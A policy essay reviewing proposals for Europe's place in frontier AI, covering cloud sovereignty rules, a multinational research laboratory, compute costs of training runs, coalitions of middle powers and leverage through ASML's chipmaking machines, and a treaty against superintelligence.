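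The Commission is more wary of American companies than Juijn and colleagues are. In *EU Unveils Sweeping Tech Sovereignty Push, Balancing Autonomy with Openness*, Jahangir (2026) reports plans to bar cloud companies from some work if they fail new sovereignty criteria. Wilson Sonsini's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026) explains that the criteria would help public bodies judge whether a service is safe from foreign control. American companies could still build for private customers, who are likely to provide most of the demand.

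Five months later the law was still under negotiation. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), updated on 18 November, reported that several European organisations supported the proposal, while critics, mostly from outside the EU, called it discriminatory. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that month that members of the European Parliament were pushing for less dependence on foreign cloud providers. Ireland, which chairs the meetings of EU governments until the end of the year, has many American companies' data centres, and Wade argues that it is steering the law in those companies' favour.

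Each delay makes the 2031 target harder to reach. If the law applies from mid-2027 and a large data centre takes two years to build, a site with a six-month permit could open at the end of 2029. With today's slowest permits, it would open in mid-2033. The *Compute Forecast* assumes that Europe decides in 2026, but the EU had not decided by December. France or Norway could still speed up their own permits without waiting for the EU.

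### Robotics and labour law

Juijn and colleagues think Europe has a better chance in robots and industrial AI than in large language models. They want European manufacturers to share production data with European AI developers, and governments to screen foreign takeovers more strictly. Screening alone wouldn't have saved the carmaker in their story, because Berlin blocked the sale but then gave in to American tariffs.

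Kaltheuner points out that the American cloud companies are also competitors in industrial AI. Amazon has more than a million industrial robots and gives robotics start-ups cloud credits. A European robot maker could end up training its machines on a rival's computers. But industrial AI needs much less than 56 GW of compute, so this is one area where European cloud companies could plausibly supply enough.

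Europe 2031 recommends the Danish flexicurity model for the labour market, in which employers can dismiss people fairly easily and the state pays generous unemployment benefits and funds retraining. Companies could then reorganise around AI faster, which Juijn and colleagues consider necessary to compete with American firms.

Von Thun objects that this treats job losses as inevitable and leaves the state to pay for them, although governments and unions can influence whether companies use AI to replace workers or to help them. Kaltheuner sees it as another concession from the public to companies. The recommendation says Europe should steer the spread of AI and share the gains fairly, but it names no tax or other way to do so. Easier dismissal is cheaper for a government to introduce than the Danish benefits, but without them it would be a much worse deal for workers. In the story, governments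 have to pay for retraining after tax revenue has begun to fall, so they would find the reform far easier to finance before the job losses than during them.

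## Europe as frontier developer: the multinational laboratory

American data centres in Europe would mostly run American models, so Europe would be in a stronger position if it also had a good model of its own. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) argues that a group of countries could build one together. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the plan, whose 29 authors include the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Maximilian Negele, who also co-led *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*.

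### Which countries, chips and researchers

Abecassis and colleagues call the possible members "AI bridge powers", meaning countries with significant AI talent, data and compute, but too little to stay at the frontier alone. Their blueprint doesn't list these countries. France, Germany, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea seem to fit, while a country with good universities but few AI chips might not. A purely European partnership would have less to pool than the one they propose.

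The compute estimate covers the G7 countries other than the United States: Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan. In October 2025 these six had the equivalent of about 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, compared with 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States. A partnership could have more, because the estimate leaves out South Korea, India and the Nordic countries, or less, because private companies presumably use many of these chips and might not give them up.

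Most of the pooled compute would come from newer machines. The blueprint lists the German supercomputer Jupiter (24,000 AI chips), the French supercomputer Alice Recoque, and five EU gigafactories with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. The gigafactories alone would have more than six times as many chips as the 79,000.

The plan also relies on talent. Of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers on Google Scholar, 87 come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. This count is generous, since it would include someone born in India who has worked in California for twenty years. Citations also favour people with long careers, while some of the people who can train a current frontier model may be young engineers who publish little. The figure therefore gives a rough indication of how many researchers might have a reason to come home, but not how many would.

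### Four ways to get frontier AI

The blueprint compares the joint project with three alternatives.

| Option | Close to the frontier? | Protects sovereignty? | Affordable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy access to closed foreign models | Several months behind, and the supplier can restrict access | No | Cheap at first, but the dependence is costly |
| Use open-weight models | More than six months behind | Partly | Yes |
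| Support a national company | Behind, because efforts are fragmented | Partly, but it may need foreign owners | No, since each country pays for the same things |
| Join a multinational partnership | Achievable | Yes | Yes, because members share the cost |

Abecassis and colleagues give their own proposal the best rating in every column, but their comparison with existing options assumes that the laboratory would work as intended. Elsewhere they write that members would probably need to invest far more to keep up as the frontier moves.

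The second row matters most. The table puts open-weight models more than six months behind the best closed ones, though another passage gives a lag of only three months for some models. Epoch AI more recently estimated an average lag of three to four months. If a joint laboratory stayed six months behind, a ministry could download a better Chinese model.

Abecassis and colleagues expect this option to get worse. They argue that once open-weight models become dangerous enough, security agencies in the leading countries will press to end their release. The laboratory would then be a kind of insurance, with a cost that is hard to justify unless open releases stop. They have continued so far, but the US government's order against two Anthropic models in June 2026 shows how quickly a government can cut off access to closed models.

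### How the laboratory would work

The economic case for pooling is that training is a fixed cost. Serving ten times as many users takes roughly ten times as much compute, but training the model costs the same however many countries use it. If training costs $6.6 billion, ten countries could each pay $660 million and then cover the cost of their own use.

That $6.6 billion is the blueprint's projection for a leading training run in 2028, which assumes the cost grows by a factor of 2.4 each year from about $0.5 billion in 2025. The most expensive computing cluster would rise from $3 billion to $20.6 billion over the same period. These figures cover a single run and a single cluster. The blueprint doesn't give a total budget for a laboratory, which would also have to pay for experiments, failed runs and the next cluster.

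The laboratory would have a few core sites, because researchers work better close together. Members could contribute money, chips, data or people and get access in proportion, much as they do at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. A director would run it day to day without asking every member for approval. Abecassis and colleagues also want it to use as little foreign-owned compute as possible, which is almost the opposite of the plan in *Europe 2031*.

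The founding members would still face a difficult decision about whether the laboratory should license its models, run them centrally for members or release them openly. If it released them openly, a country could pay nothing and use the models once they were finished. Licensing avoids this, but members would have to agree on which companies get the models and at what price.

Under the blueprint, the laboratory would bet on new algorithms and on reliability, which hospitals and banks need and current models may not offer. The blueprint doesn't promise that the laboratory would overtake the American leaders, but even if it stayed slightly behind, it would train people and give its members more weight in negotiations.

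Speed is the weakest part of the plan. It cites CERN, Airbus and the fusion project ITER as precedents but acknowledges that an AI laboratory would have to be much faster. ITER is many years behind schedule, and a similar delay would cause an AI laboratory to fail because the frontier keeps advancing.

### CERN for AI and EuroStack

The Centre for Future Generations had already published a more detailed proposal in January 2025. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) calls for a laboratory for trustworthy general-purpose AI that would cost €30 to 35 billion in its first three years. The think tank's first report on the idea, *CERN for AI* (International Center for Future Generations), had concluded that this kind of investment was too large for any single European government or company.

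The laboratory would be modelled on ARPA, the American defence research agency that gives programme directors money and a lot of freedom in choosing projects. Despite its name, it wouldn't be organised much like CERN. On one track, directors would fund teams at universities and companies. On the other, the laboratory's own staff would build large models under tighter security.

The first members would be the countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, along with trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Legally, it would be a Joint Undertaking, a type of body that already exists in EU law. A board of member countries would have the final say. One expert board would check that research served the mission, and another would advise on scaling and deployment. This structure is clearer than the Oxford plan's, but it puts more committees around a director who is supposed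 to act quickly.

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage thought the main thing holding back a CERN for AI was the lack of a detailed plan that fitted the interests of companies and countries. The Centre's proposal, which Brundage commented on before publication, supplies much of the institutional detail. It is still hard to see why a company like Mistral would welcome a publicly funded competitor, unless the company got the competitor's models or compute on good terms.

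EuroStack has the much wider aim of building Europe's own digital infrastructure, from semiconductors and cloud services to AI platforms and shared data (IO+, *Europe must build its own digital future*). *EuroStack*, an analysis published by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, estimates that this would take about €300 billion and a decade. A European Sovereign Technology Fund would supply the money and could start with €10 billion for demonstration projects, according to CEPS (2025).

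EuroStack would spend an average of €30 billion a year, nearly three times as much as CERN for AI, but it would have to divide the money among all the layers of the technology stack. The Centre for Future Generations' estimate implies that making a fifth of the world's chips would take up most of the budget. Abecassis and colleagues explicitly reject this approach and would concentrate on models. Their laboratory would depend on American chips for years, and the US government could stop it from growing by blocking their sale.

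### What Europe was building in late 2026

Mistral is Europe's best-known developer of large language models. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion, including €1.3 billion from ASML, which became its largest shareholder. OpenAI raised about sixty times as much in a single round the following March. McNeil (2026) reported in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* that Mistral ran one of the EU's largest AI data centres near Paris but hadn't kept pace with OpenAI or China's DeepSeek. This fits the lag Negele and colleagues found among European developers.

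The gigafactories are late. The Oxford plan included five by 2027, but the Commission opened bidding only on 30 July 2026, for seven sites. Each would have at least 100,000 advanced chips and about four times the power of the AI data centres now running in the EU. The Commission is offering €10 billion and hopes for another €20 billion from private investors. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) noted that only about €1 billion was firmly committed and that the chips would still be American. If building takes two years, the first site is unlikely to be ready before late 2028.

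On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched a joint laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). The French presidency's press release, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), describes a non-profit laboratory that will publish its research and look "beyond large language models". It is meant for projects too slow for venture capital and too large for universities. The laboratory is expected to begin work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

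EFAI starts with more than €1 billion. Private partners have pledged €800 million over five years. They include Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns the supermarket chain Lidl, and the American chipmaker AMD. The member countries also plan to provide 100 million chip-hours a year on public computers.

It isn't clear how EFAI relates to the Frontier AI Initiative, an earlier Franco-German plan for work on advanced models. France and Germany had also jointly called for European AI sovereignty in June (Euronews, *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech*, 2026). EFAI pools compute and involves several governments, which makes it closer to the Oxford plan than anything Europe had before. But its budget is about a thirtieth of what the Centre for Future Generations wanted, and Britain isn't a founder.

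Eight European groups, including Mistral, Airbus and BMW, have also promised to work together to speed up AI, according to Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (2026). Their projects could yield up to €150 billion a year. If even a small part of that became orders for European models, Mistral could pay for larger training runs without waiting for government funding.

### How long a training run takes

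Europe's small share of world compute doesn't rule out training a good model. Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, which is about the speed of an H100. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, so assume that training uses 40 per cent of their capacity. Together they complete

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second.

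A run of 10^26 operations then takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

That much compute would have been enough to train most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Sam McCandlish, who co-founded Anthropic with Kaplan, said that some models needed far less and that outsiders usually overestimate the amount, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), published by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

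The table applies the same assumptions about speed and use to European machines.

| Machine | Chips | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| One planned gigafactory | 100,000 | 29 days |
| All AI clusters of the G7 without the United States, October 2025 | 79,000 | 37 days |
| Jupiter | 24,000 | 121 days |
| EFAI's chip-hours, spread over a year | 11,400 | 253 days |

The second row is unrealistic because those chips are in several countries and have other users. Jupiter, a public computer Europe already has, could do one such run in four months if its other scientific users gave it up for that time. EFAI could do about 1.4 such runs a year if it did nothing else.

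The run would also be fairly cheap. Its 69 million chip-hours would cost about $174 million at an assumed price of $2.50 an hour. The blueprint projected $1.1 billion for a leading run in 2026, although that figure is for the models that use the most compute. If a good model needs much less compute than the largest runs, a latecomer can afford one attempt, and perhaps a second if the first fails.

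### Why one affordable run is not enough

Anthropic's strongest models may not be below the limit. In a reply to backslashN on LessWrong (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and Claude Mythos and Fable could be among them. Anthropic also has better models than its public ones. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, describes three internal models from August, September and November 2026, the last well ahead of Fable 5.2. A laboratory that matched the best public model would therefore still be behind Anthropic.

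The final run is also a small part of the work. Before it, researchers try many ideas on smaller models, and most of those ideas presumably fail. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's computing bill at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. At that rate, Anthropic would spend EFAI's first €1 billion in less than two weeks and the three-year budget of CERN for AI in about a year. Part of Anthropic's spending goes on serving customers, which a research laboratory could largely avoid, but the difference is still enormous.

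Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how much research compute matters. In it, progress in AI software is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

With equally good researchers and a tenth of the compute, a laboratory would progress at 35 per cent of the leader's speed (0.1^0.45). It would need about 6.6 times as much research labour to match the leader. Labour includes the work of AI systems, so a leader with better models would have an advantage in both labour and compute. The exponents are uncertain, but a European laboratory would need a very large advantage in talent under any plausible values.

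Small experiments can also mislead. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many new methods help little, or even hurt, in small training runs and become valuable only in large ones. In a hypothetical example, a method that improves efficiency by 10 per cent in a run of 10^20 operations makes a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. A laboratory that could afford only the small test might well drop the method.

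Anthropic's models need so little compute partly because of methods it doesn't publish. When the evaluator METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers" (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). If European methods were a fifth as efficient, the 29-day run would take 145 days.

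The talent plan could help here because returning researchers bring experience. They couldn't legally bring trade secrets, but they would know which ideas had failed, and that alone could save a lot of compute. For this purpose, twenty engineers from recent training teams might be more useful to Europe than all 87 of the famous names.

### Robots instead of language models

Juijn and colleagues would prefer Europe to invest in robotics and industrial AI rather than in large language models, where they think it is unlikely to compete. They describe European policy as accepting inferior products while hoping that "worthwhile but unlikely moonshots" succeed.

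Daan Juijn and Alex Petropoulos, who co-wrote *Europe 2031*, had helped write the proposal for a CERN for AI seventeen months earlier. That proposal treated DeepSeek's success as an opening for newcomers and warned against assuming that "the player with the deepest pockets" would win, although it added that money and compute still mattered. *Europe 2031* criticises European officials for taking a stronger version of the same lesson from DeepSeek. The spending gap grew a lot between the two reports, so it was reasonable for them to change their minds. Anthropic's recent figures slightly support their earlier position, because they show that Europe can afford a training run for a very good model. The figures also support the later position, since a company with a lot of research compute and secret methods is hard to catch.

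Robotics looks like a more open contest. Negele and colleagues found that AI had progressed more slowly on physical tasks than on cognitive ones, and that many impressive robot demonstrations were remotely controlled by a person. European manufacturers have data that American laboratories lack, because the experience of running a machine-tool factory isn't available on the internet.

But a robot that understands spoken instructions and plans its own work needs a general model as well as good motors. If the best models come from the United States, European robot makers depend on American companies for part of their product. Europe would therefore need access to a decent general model even if it specialised in robots. An open-weight model might be enough, because many factory tasks don't require the newest AI, and a model running inside a machine has to be small and fast.

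EFAI's interest in work beyond language models is compatible with both strategies. With its present budget it has little hope of matching Claude or GPT, but a laboratory of that size could plausibly develop a new approach to robot learning. The larger investment in general models makes more sense if AI progress slows, as it does in the Plateau scenario, where a European company nearly catches up. In late 2026 there was little sign of a slowdown.

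### Would another contender speed up the race?

Some people who worry about advanced AI don't want Europe to catch up. A new laboratory near the frontier could make the existing ones hurry. It could also compete with them for safety researchers and give thieves another place to steal a dangerous model. Abecassis and colleagues also promise members stronger military capabilities, which gives Washington and Beijing a reason to treat the laboratory as a rival.

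They answer that a responsible laboratory could start a "race to the top". Researchers are scarce and many care about safety, so other developers might have to improve their practices to keep them. Anthropic is a mixed precedent. Its founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and the company now publishes data to help developers slow down together. But it also makes some of the strongest models in the world, which puts pressure on other developers.

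A European laboratory that stayed a year behind the leaders would probably have little effect on their pace. The danger of speeding them up increases as the laboratory catches up, so the objection is strongest if the project succeeds.

A multinational laboratory could also make voluntary limits harder to agree on. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories stop at common limits until they can better understand and monitor their models. One of the measures would be pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before further training. If each laboratory independently had a 90 per cent chance of keeping to a limit, the chance that all of them would do so would be 66 per cent with four laboratories and 59 per cent with five. European governments could reduce this problem by writing the limits into the laboratory's founding treaty, which they can't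 do for a private company in California.

EFAI's commitment to open science is a separate risk. The LessWrong user backslashN notes that Plan A, the proposal in *AI 2040*, allows developers to share new algorithms because inspectors would watch every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If a strong model needs less than 10^26 operations, more clusters could be dangerous. On the assumptions above, 10,000 chips could finish a run of that size in about ten months. Publishing a more efficient method would help European start-ups, but also anyone else with that many chips.

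The two-track design of CERN for AI offers a partial solution, because the laboratory could publish its work on reliability and oversight while withholding methods for building stronger models. Deciding which results to publish would be difficult, since a technique that makes a model easier to control often makes it more useful too.

Safety is another argument for building the laboratory. European officials now have to judge frontier models with little experience of making them. A training run of 10^26 operations would be ten times the AI Act's threshold for the most powerful models. The laboratory could lend staff who had trained such a model to the AI Office, and their experience would be useful even if the model was a year out of date.

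## Europe as partner or broker: coalitions of states

Europe could also seek access and influence by joining other states, which might be quicker than waiting for a European laboratory to catch up. Three proposals for such a coalition differ mainly in how they treat the United States. Researchers at an American think tank want allies to build data centres with the United States. Juijn and colleagues want eight countries to bargain with it, and two AI safety organisations want middle powers to stop anyone, including the United States, from creating superintelligence.

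### An American-led coalition for compute

In *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that democracies should build the world's AI infrastructure together under American leadership. They propose "a loose network of partners" with no formal structure, whose members needn't agree on every AI policy. Its purpose is to keep democracies ahead of authoritarian states, above all China.

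The United States needs partners because its grids are short of capacity and local opposition is growing. The Gulf states can build quickly, but they are a risky place to concentrate data centres. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain.

Europe would contribute northern wind and hydropower, ASML's machines, experienced manufacturers and a lot of money. Its listed companies are worth about €16 trillion, and Norway's state pension fund is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund. In return, European governments would get tax revenue, quicker approval of investments between allies and more say over AI rules. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think governments can more easily regulate and bargain with companies that have already invested in their territory. They compare countries that host a lot of compute to OPEC's oil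 exporters, and write that losing even a single-digit share of world supply could hurt others if its hosts could credibly take it offline. Europe's share of 3 to 5 per cent would just about qualify, although Juijn and colleagues aim for 15 per cent.

The paper's financial model of a 100 MW data centre in ten countries is probably its most useful part for Europeans. A one-year delay costs an American site about $550 million over its lifetime, compared with $441 million if electricity prices doubled. A typical project takes 24 months from approval to the first running chips in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany, which ranks last.

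This gives a host country bargaining power. If Germany cut its timeline by a year, each 100 MW site might be worth roughly half a billion dollars more to its owner. The government could ask for part of that value, for example as capacity reserved for European customers. This estimate is rough because the $550 million figure is for an American site and much of the data required for the model is private.

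Very little in the proposal stops Washington from changing the terms later, because a loose network has no court, no voting rules and no penalty for a member that breaks a promise. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call allies' worries about American reliability understandable, but answer that American technology, capital and leadership remain indispensable. Europeans might accept bad terms for that reason, but it doesn't give Washington a reason to offer good ones.

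One proposal is to rank countries for access to advanced chips, perhaps by negotiation with allies. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule with such a ranking, but without that negotiation. It put ten EU countries in the top group and the other seventeen, including Poland, in the group below. The Trump administration withdrew the rule four months later, so the terms changed twice in half a year, and Europeans had little say either time.

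Four days after the Carnegie paper came out, the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using its two newest models. Earlier that month, *Allies and partners* (Scott and Pan, 2026) had warned that allies feared an American "kill switch". The brief, written for the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, advised the government to make contingency plans with its allies and give them better assurances that services would continue.

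An American assurance would be more credible if the United States stood to lose something by breaking it. The research organisation Forethought mentions an extreme version, in which American data centres would be somewhere easy to attack, such as in space. The United States would be unlikely to agree unless it badly needed the deal. Forethought also advises middle powers to build factories, robots, batteries and chips, because powerful AI will need all of them.

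### Eight middle powers

Juijn and colleagues want the Netherlands, Germany and France to form a small coalition with Norway, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea. The members would use their positions in the AI supply chain to demand access to frontier models, or safer and more reliable ones. They could also mediate between the United States and China, which Juijn and colleagues think might be their most important role.

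The coalition has only eight countries because the EU has too many members to act quickly. In the epilogue of *Europe 2031*, Caroline blames the loss of ASML partly on the attempt to coordinate 27 governments. She would have let the European Commission assist the coalition but not run it.

The non-European members would add a lot of leverage. Japan makes advanced chipmaking equipment, and South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Scott and Pan list this memory among the United States' current weak spots. If South Korea stopped deliveries, manufacturers would run out within months and could no longer finish AI chips. An embargo on memory would therefore work sooner than one on lithography machines, which affects chips that nobody has started making yet.

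But even in a smaller group, the Dutch government would still hold the most important veto. In the story, the Netherlands, Britain and Japan escape the American rationing, so they would have to risk their own access to help France and Germany. Washington could keep the coalition divided just by treating its members differently.

To hold together, the group would need to agree in advance on how to support members that suffer losses. Germany and France could promise to cover part of ASML's losses and share their own computing capacity with any member that lost American services. The coalition would also have to rely mostly on export licences, building permits and public contracts. Germany, France and the Netherlands can't impose tariffs on their own, because the EU sets trade policy, and the other five have no part in the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument.

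Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that coalitions without the United States would lack the scale to compete with China, or would push democracies into unequal partnerships with states that don't share their principles. This objection to the eight-country plan is weaker than it seems, because the member countries only have to supply things that others need. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) similarly argues for small partnerships based on complementary strengths. Defence is a harder problem, because all eight countries have military alliances with the United States, and thousands of American troops are stationed in Germany, Japan and South Korea.

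### A coalition against superintelligence

In 2025 researchers at Conjecture, a London AI company, and ControlAI, a campaign group, proposed that middle powers act together to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence. They think that otherwise a country that can't compete can only ally itself with a superpower and hope the winner respects its independence. They call this the "Vassal's Wager", which fairly describes the risk Europe would take in the Compute Coalition.

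Conjecture and ControlAI want every country to join an inspection system like the one MIRI drafted. MIRI relies on the United States and China to lead, but the Conjecture and ControlAI plan would start without either superpower and try to force both to join.

The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's GDP and 20 per cent of its population. They would then restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. The agreement would also define red lines for AI research and attach a penalty to each. As a country's research became more dangerous, the penalties would rise from stricter export controls to targeted sanctions, a broad embargo and finally complete economic isolation. All members would act simultaneously so that the target couldn't concentrate its retaliation on one of them. In extreme cases, they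 could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to use military force in self-defence.

The threshold is sensible because a government can sign without angering Washington at once, as it doesn't have to impose any sanctions until enough others have joined. But it requires a much larger coalition than the one in *Europe 2031*, whose eight countries have roughly 19 per cent of world GDP and less than 6 per cent of world population. Adding the rest of the EU raises the population share to about 9 per cent. Adding India as well would be enough to reach the threshold. Without India, the coalition would need several other large countries, such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil.

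By restricting AI services from outside the coalition, European governments would immediately cut off their own hospitals and companies from American and Chinese models. In *Europe 2031*, Washington threatens to impose the same kind of cutoff on them. A government would accept this loss only if it thought superintelligence was a much greater danger than falling behind.

The timing of sanctions is critical. If the superpowers believe that superintelligence is close and will give them a decisive advantage, they may accept enormous temporary losses, and even complete isolation might not stop them. Sanctions would have had a better chance before AI began to write most of the code at the leading laboratories.

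Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, calls the paper admirably honest about what such a plan would take, including threats to sabotage a former ally's digital infrastructure. He can't see the US government letting another country dictate its AI policy, partly because a president could easily win votes by refusing. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, argues that AI that could wipe out humanity is in no country's interest. This is true, but the argument persuades only governments that think the danger is real. Miotti, who runs ControlAI, would probably achieve more by convincing Washington and Beijing of the danger than by threatening them.

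| | Compute Coalition | Eight middle powers | Conjecture and ControlAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | The United States and its democratic partners | The Netherlands, Germany, France, Norway, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea | States with a fifth of world GDP and population |
| Assets | Land, power, capital and the chip supply chain | Chipmaking machines, memory, energy and talent | Markets, export controls and, as a last resort, force |
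| Demands | Investment and a say over AI rules | Frontier access, safer models and talks between the two powers | An end to the development of superintelligence |
| Likely breaking point | Washington changes the terms | Members accept separate American offers | Members refuse to bear the cost of sanctions |

### What a refusal by ASML would cost

The Netherlands, with the support of the other seven countries, could refuse to deliver or service EUV machines until Washington guarantees all eight access to frontier AI. In Juijn and colleagues' story, the EU considers this only for American factories in Arizona. TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan, so the refusal would have to include Taiwan to have much effect, and it would then punish a government that had done nothing to Europe. South Korea's memory makers also use EUV machines and would need an exemption.

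Outsiders don't know how long chipmakers could manage without ASML's engineers. The following example therefore uses invented but plausible assumptions, apart from the last one:

- Chipmakers supply enough chips for 5 GW of new AI capacity every month.
- New machines would have raised that output by 2 per cent of its present level each month. The loss begins six months after the refusal, because factories are still installing machines that have already arrived.
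- Spare parts last three months. After that, another 5 per cent of present output stops each month.
- A chip needs six months to get from the lithography machine to a working data centre.
- Each gigawatt earns $2 billion a month, based on Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimate of almost $200 million for 100 MW.

| Months after the refusal | Missing capacity if only deliveries stop | Missing capacity if service stops too | Lost income a month if both stop |
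|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | None | None | None |
| 12 | None | 1.5 GW | $3 billion |
| 18 | 2.1 GW | 13.4 GW | $27 billion |
| 24 | 7.8 GW | 37.8 GW | $76 billion |

After two years, stopping service as well makes the shortage almost five times as large. But almost nothing happens in the first year, and every existing data centre keeps running.

Europe would lose money immediately. ASML sold €28.3 billion of machines and services in 2024, so it could lose up to €2.4 billion in sales a month. If Washington retaliated by cutting off American AI, and that AI contributed 1 per cent of the EU's GDP, the EU would lose another €15 billion a month, bringing the total to about $20 billion a month. The AI companies' monthly losses would not exceed Europe's until the seventeenth month, by which time Europe would have lost around $330 billion and the companies $67 billion.

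Europe's bargaining position weakens as it becomes more dependent on American AI. If American AI contributed 0.2 per cent of GDP, the companies' monthly losses would overtake Europe's after 14 months, but at 5 per cent this would take more than two years. The result depends less on the exact figures than on the long delay before a shortage of machines leads to a shortage of data centres. Europe would do better to bargain early, while it could still manage without American models.

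Cutting off Europe would also reduce the harm to the United States. If European customers had been using 10 GW, American companies could give that capacity to customers at home and wouldn't notice a shortage until about the seventeenth month. Washington could go further and block exports of American parts. That might leave ASML unable to build machines for anybody, because it makes important parts of its EUV light sources in San Diego. The US government could also try to make ASML's American staff keep servicing factories in the United States.

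Financial markets might help Europe. Investors value AI companies largely for their expected growth, so shares could fall on the day of the announcement, more than a year before any data centre ran short of chips. A president who watched the stock market might want a quick settlement. But European shares would fall too, and ASML's shareholders and chipmakers worldwide would put pressure on the Dutch government.

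A threat is useful only if the other side thinks it might be carried out. If Washington saw a 10 per cent chance that the Dutch would hold out for seventeen months, the expected cost to American companies would be about $7 billion. Washington might grant European agencies early access to new models, or promise them notice before any restriction, because both would cost it much less. It wouldn't give up superintelligence, which some of its officials may think is worth trillions. The same machines could therefore give the eight countries enough leverage to win their modest demands, but not the much larger one from Conjecture and ControlAI.

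Europe could make the threat more believable by promising to stop servicing the machines only if Washington first cut off its access to American AI. By then, Europe would already be suffering most of the harm that carrying out the threat would bring. Such a policy might deter a cut-off, but it wouldn't get Europe anything it doesn't already have.

### Can an ally be a neutral broker?

Allies have sometimes carried messages between rivals. In 1971 Pakistan, which was allied with Washington and had good relations with Beijing, helped arrange Henry Kissinger's secret visit to China. Such a broker needs both sides to trust it with a message, but it doesn't have to be neutral.

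Inspecting data centres is more difficult. China would have to believe that a Dutch or British inspector wouldn't pass Chinese secrets to the United States. The Netherlands has restricted lithography exports to China at Washington's request, which makes that harder to believe. An international agency could partly solve this problem by using teams of mixed nationality. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs inspectors from many countries and lets governments reject individual inspectors.

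In the Centre for Future Generations' "Multipolar World" scenario, the EU becomes an inspector only after its relations with Washington break down, and that break may help make the EU acceptable to China. In the Centre's Diplomacy scenario, where relations improve, the EU has no such role.

The Compute Coalition would make neutrality harder, because its stated purpose is to stay ahead of China. The eight-country group would struggle to mediate for a different reason: it would be threatening the United States while asking it to accept the group as a mediator. It could leave the threats to some members and the talks to others. Norway, for example, could lead the talks, since it has no company like ASML to use as leverage and has long hosted peace negotiations, though as a NATO member it isn't neutral either.

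Switzerland seems a more natural broker. It belongs to neither NATO nor the EU, and it has represented American interests in Iran since 1980. But neutrality can limit a country's access to technology. The American chip rule of January 2025 put Switzerland in the second group, below NATO members such as Norway and the Netherlands. The main scenarios don't name Switzerland as a broker, perhaps because a country that only hosts talks and provides inspectors is less interesting to write about.

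A broker might start with something both the United States and China want. *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, an article on the National University of Singapore's website, warns that faulty or compromised AI could start or escalate a war. A hotline for AI accidents would reduce that danger without requiring either side to stop building models or open its data centres. Brookings advises middle powers to avoid self-sufficiency and keep their valuable partnerships while preserving a choice between the two powers. Arranging a hotline would fit that advice because US allies could do it without leaving their alliances.

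### The Paris Call and the UN

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron brought together about fifty leaders, company executives and researchers, in Paris and by video, to agree on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments that signed it: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. It also lists ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI.

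Six of the eight countries in Juijn and colleagues' coalition had therefore signed within a day. The other two, Germany and South Korea, are on neither list. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States didn't sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

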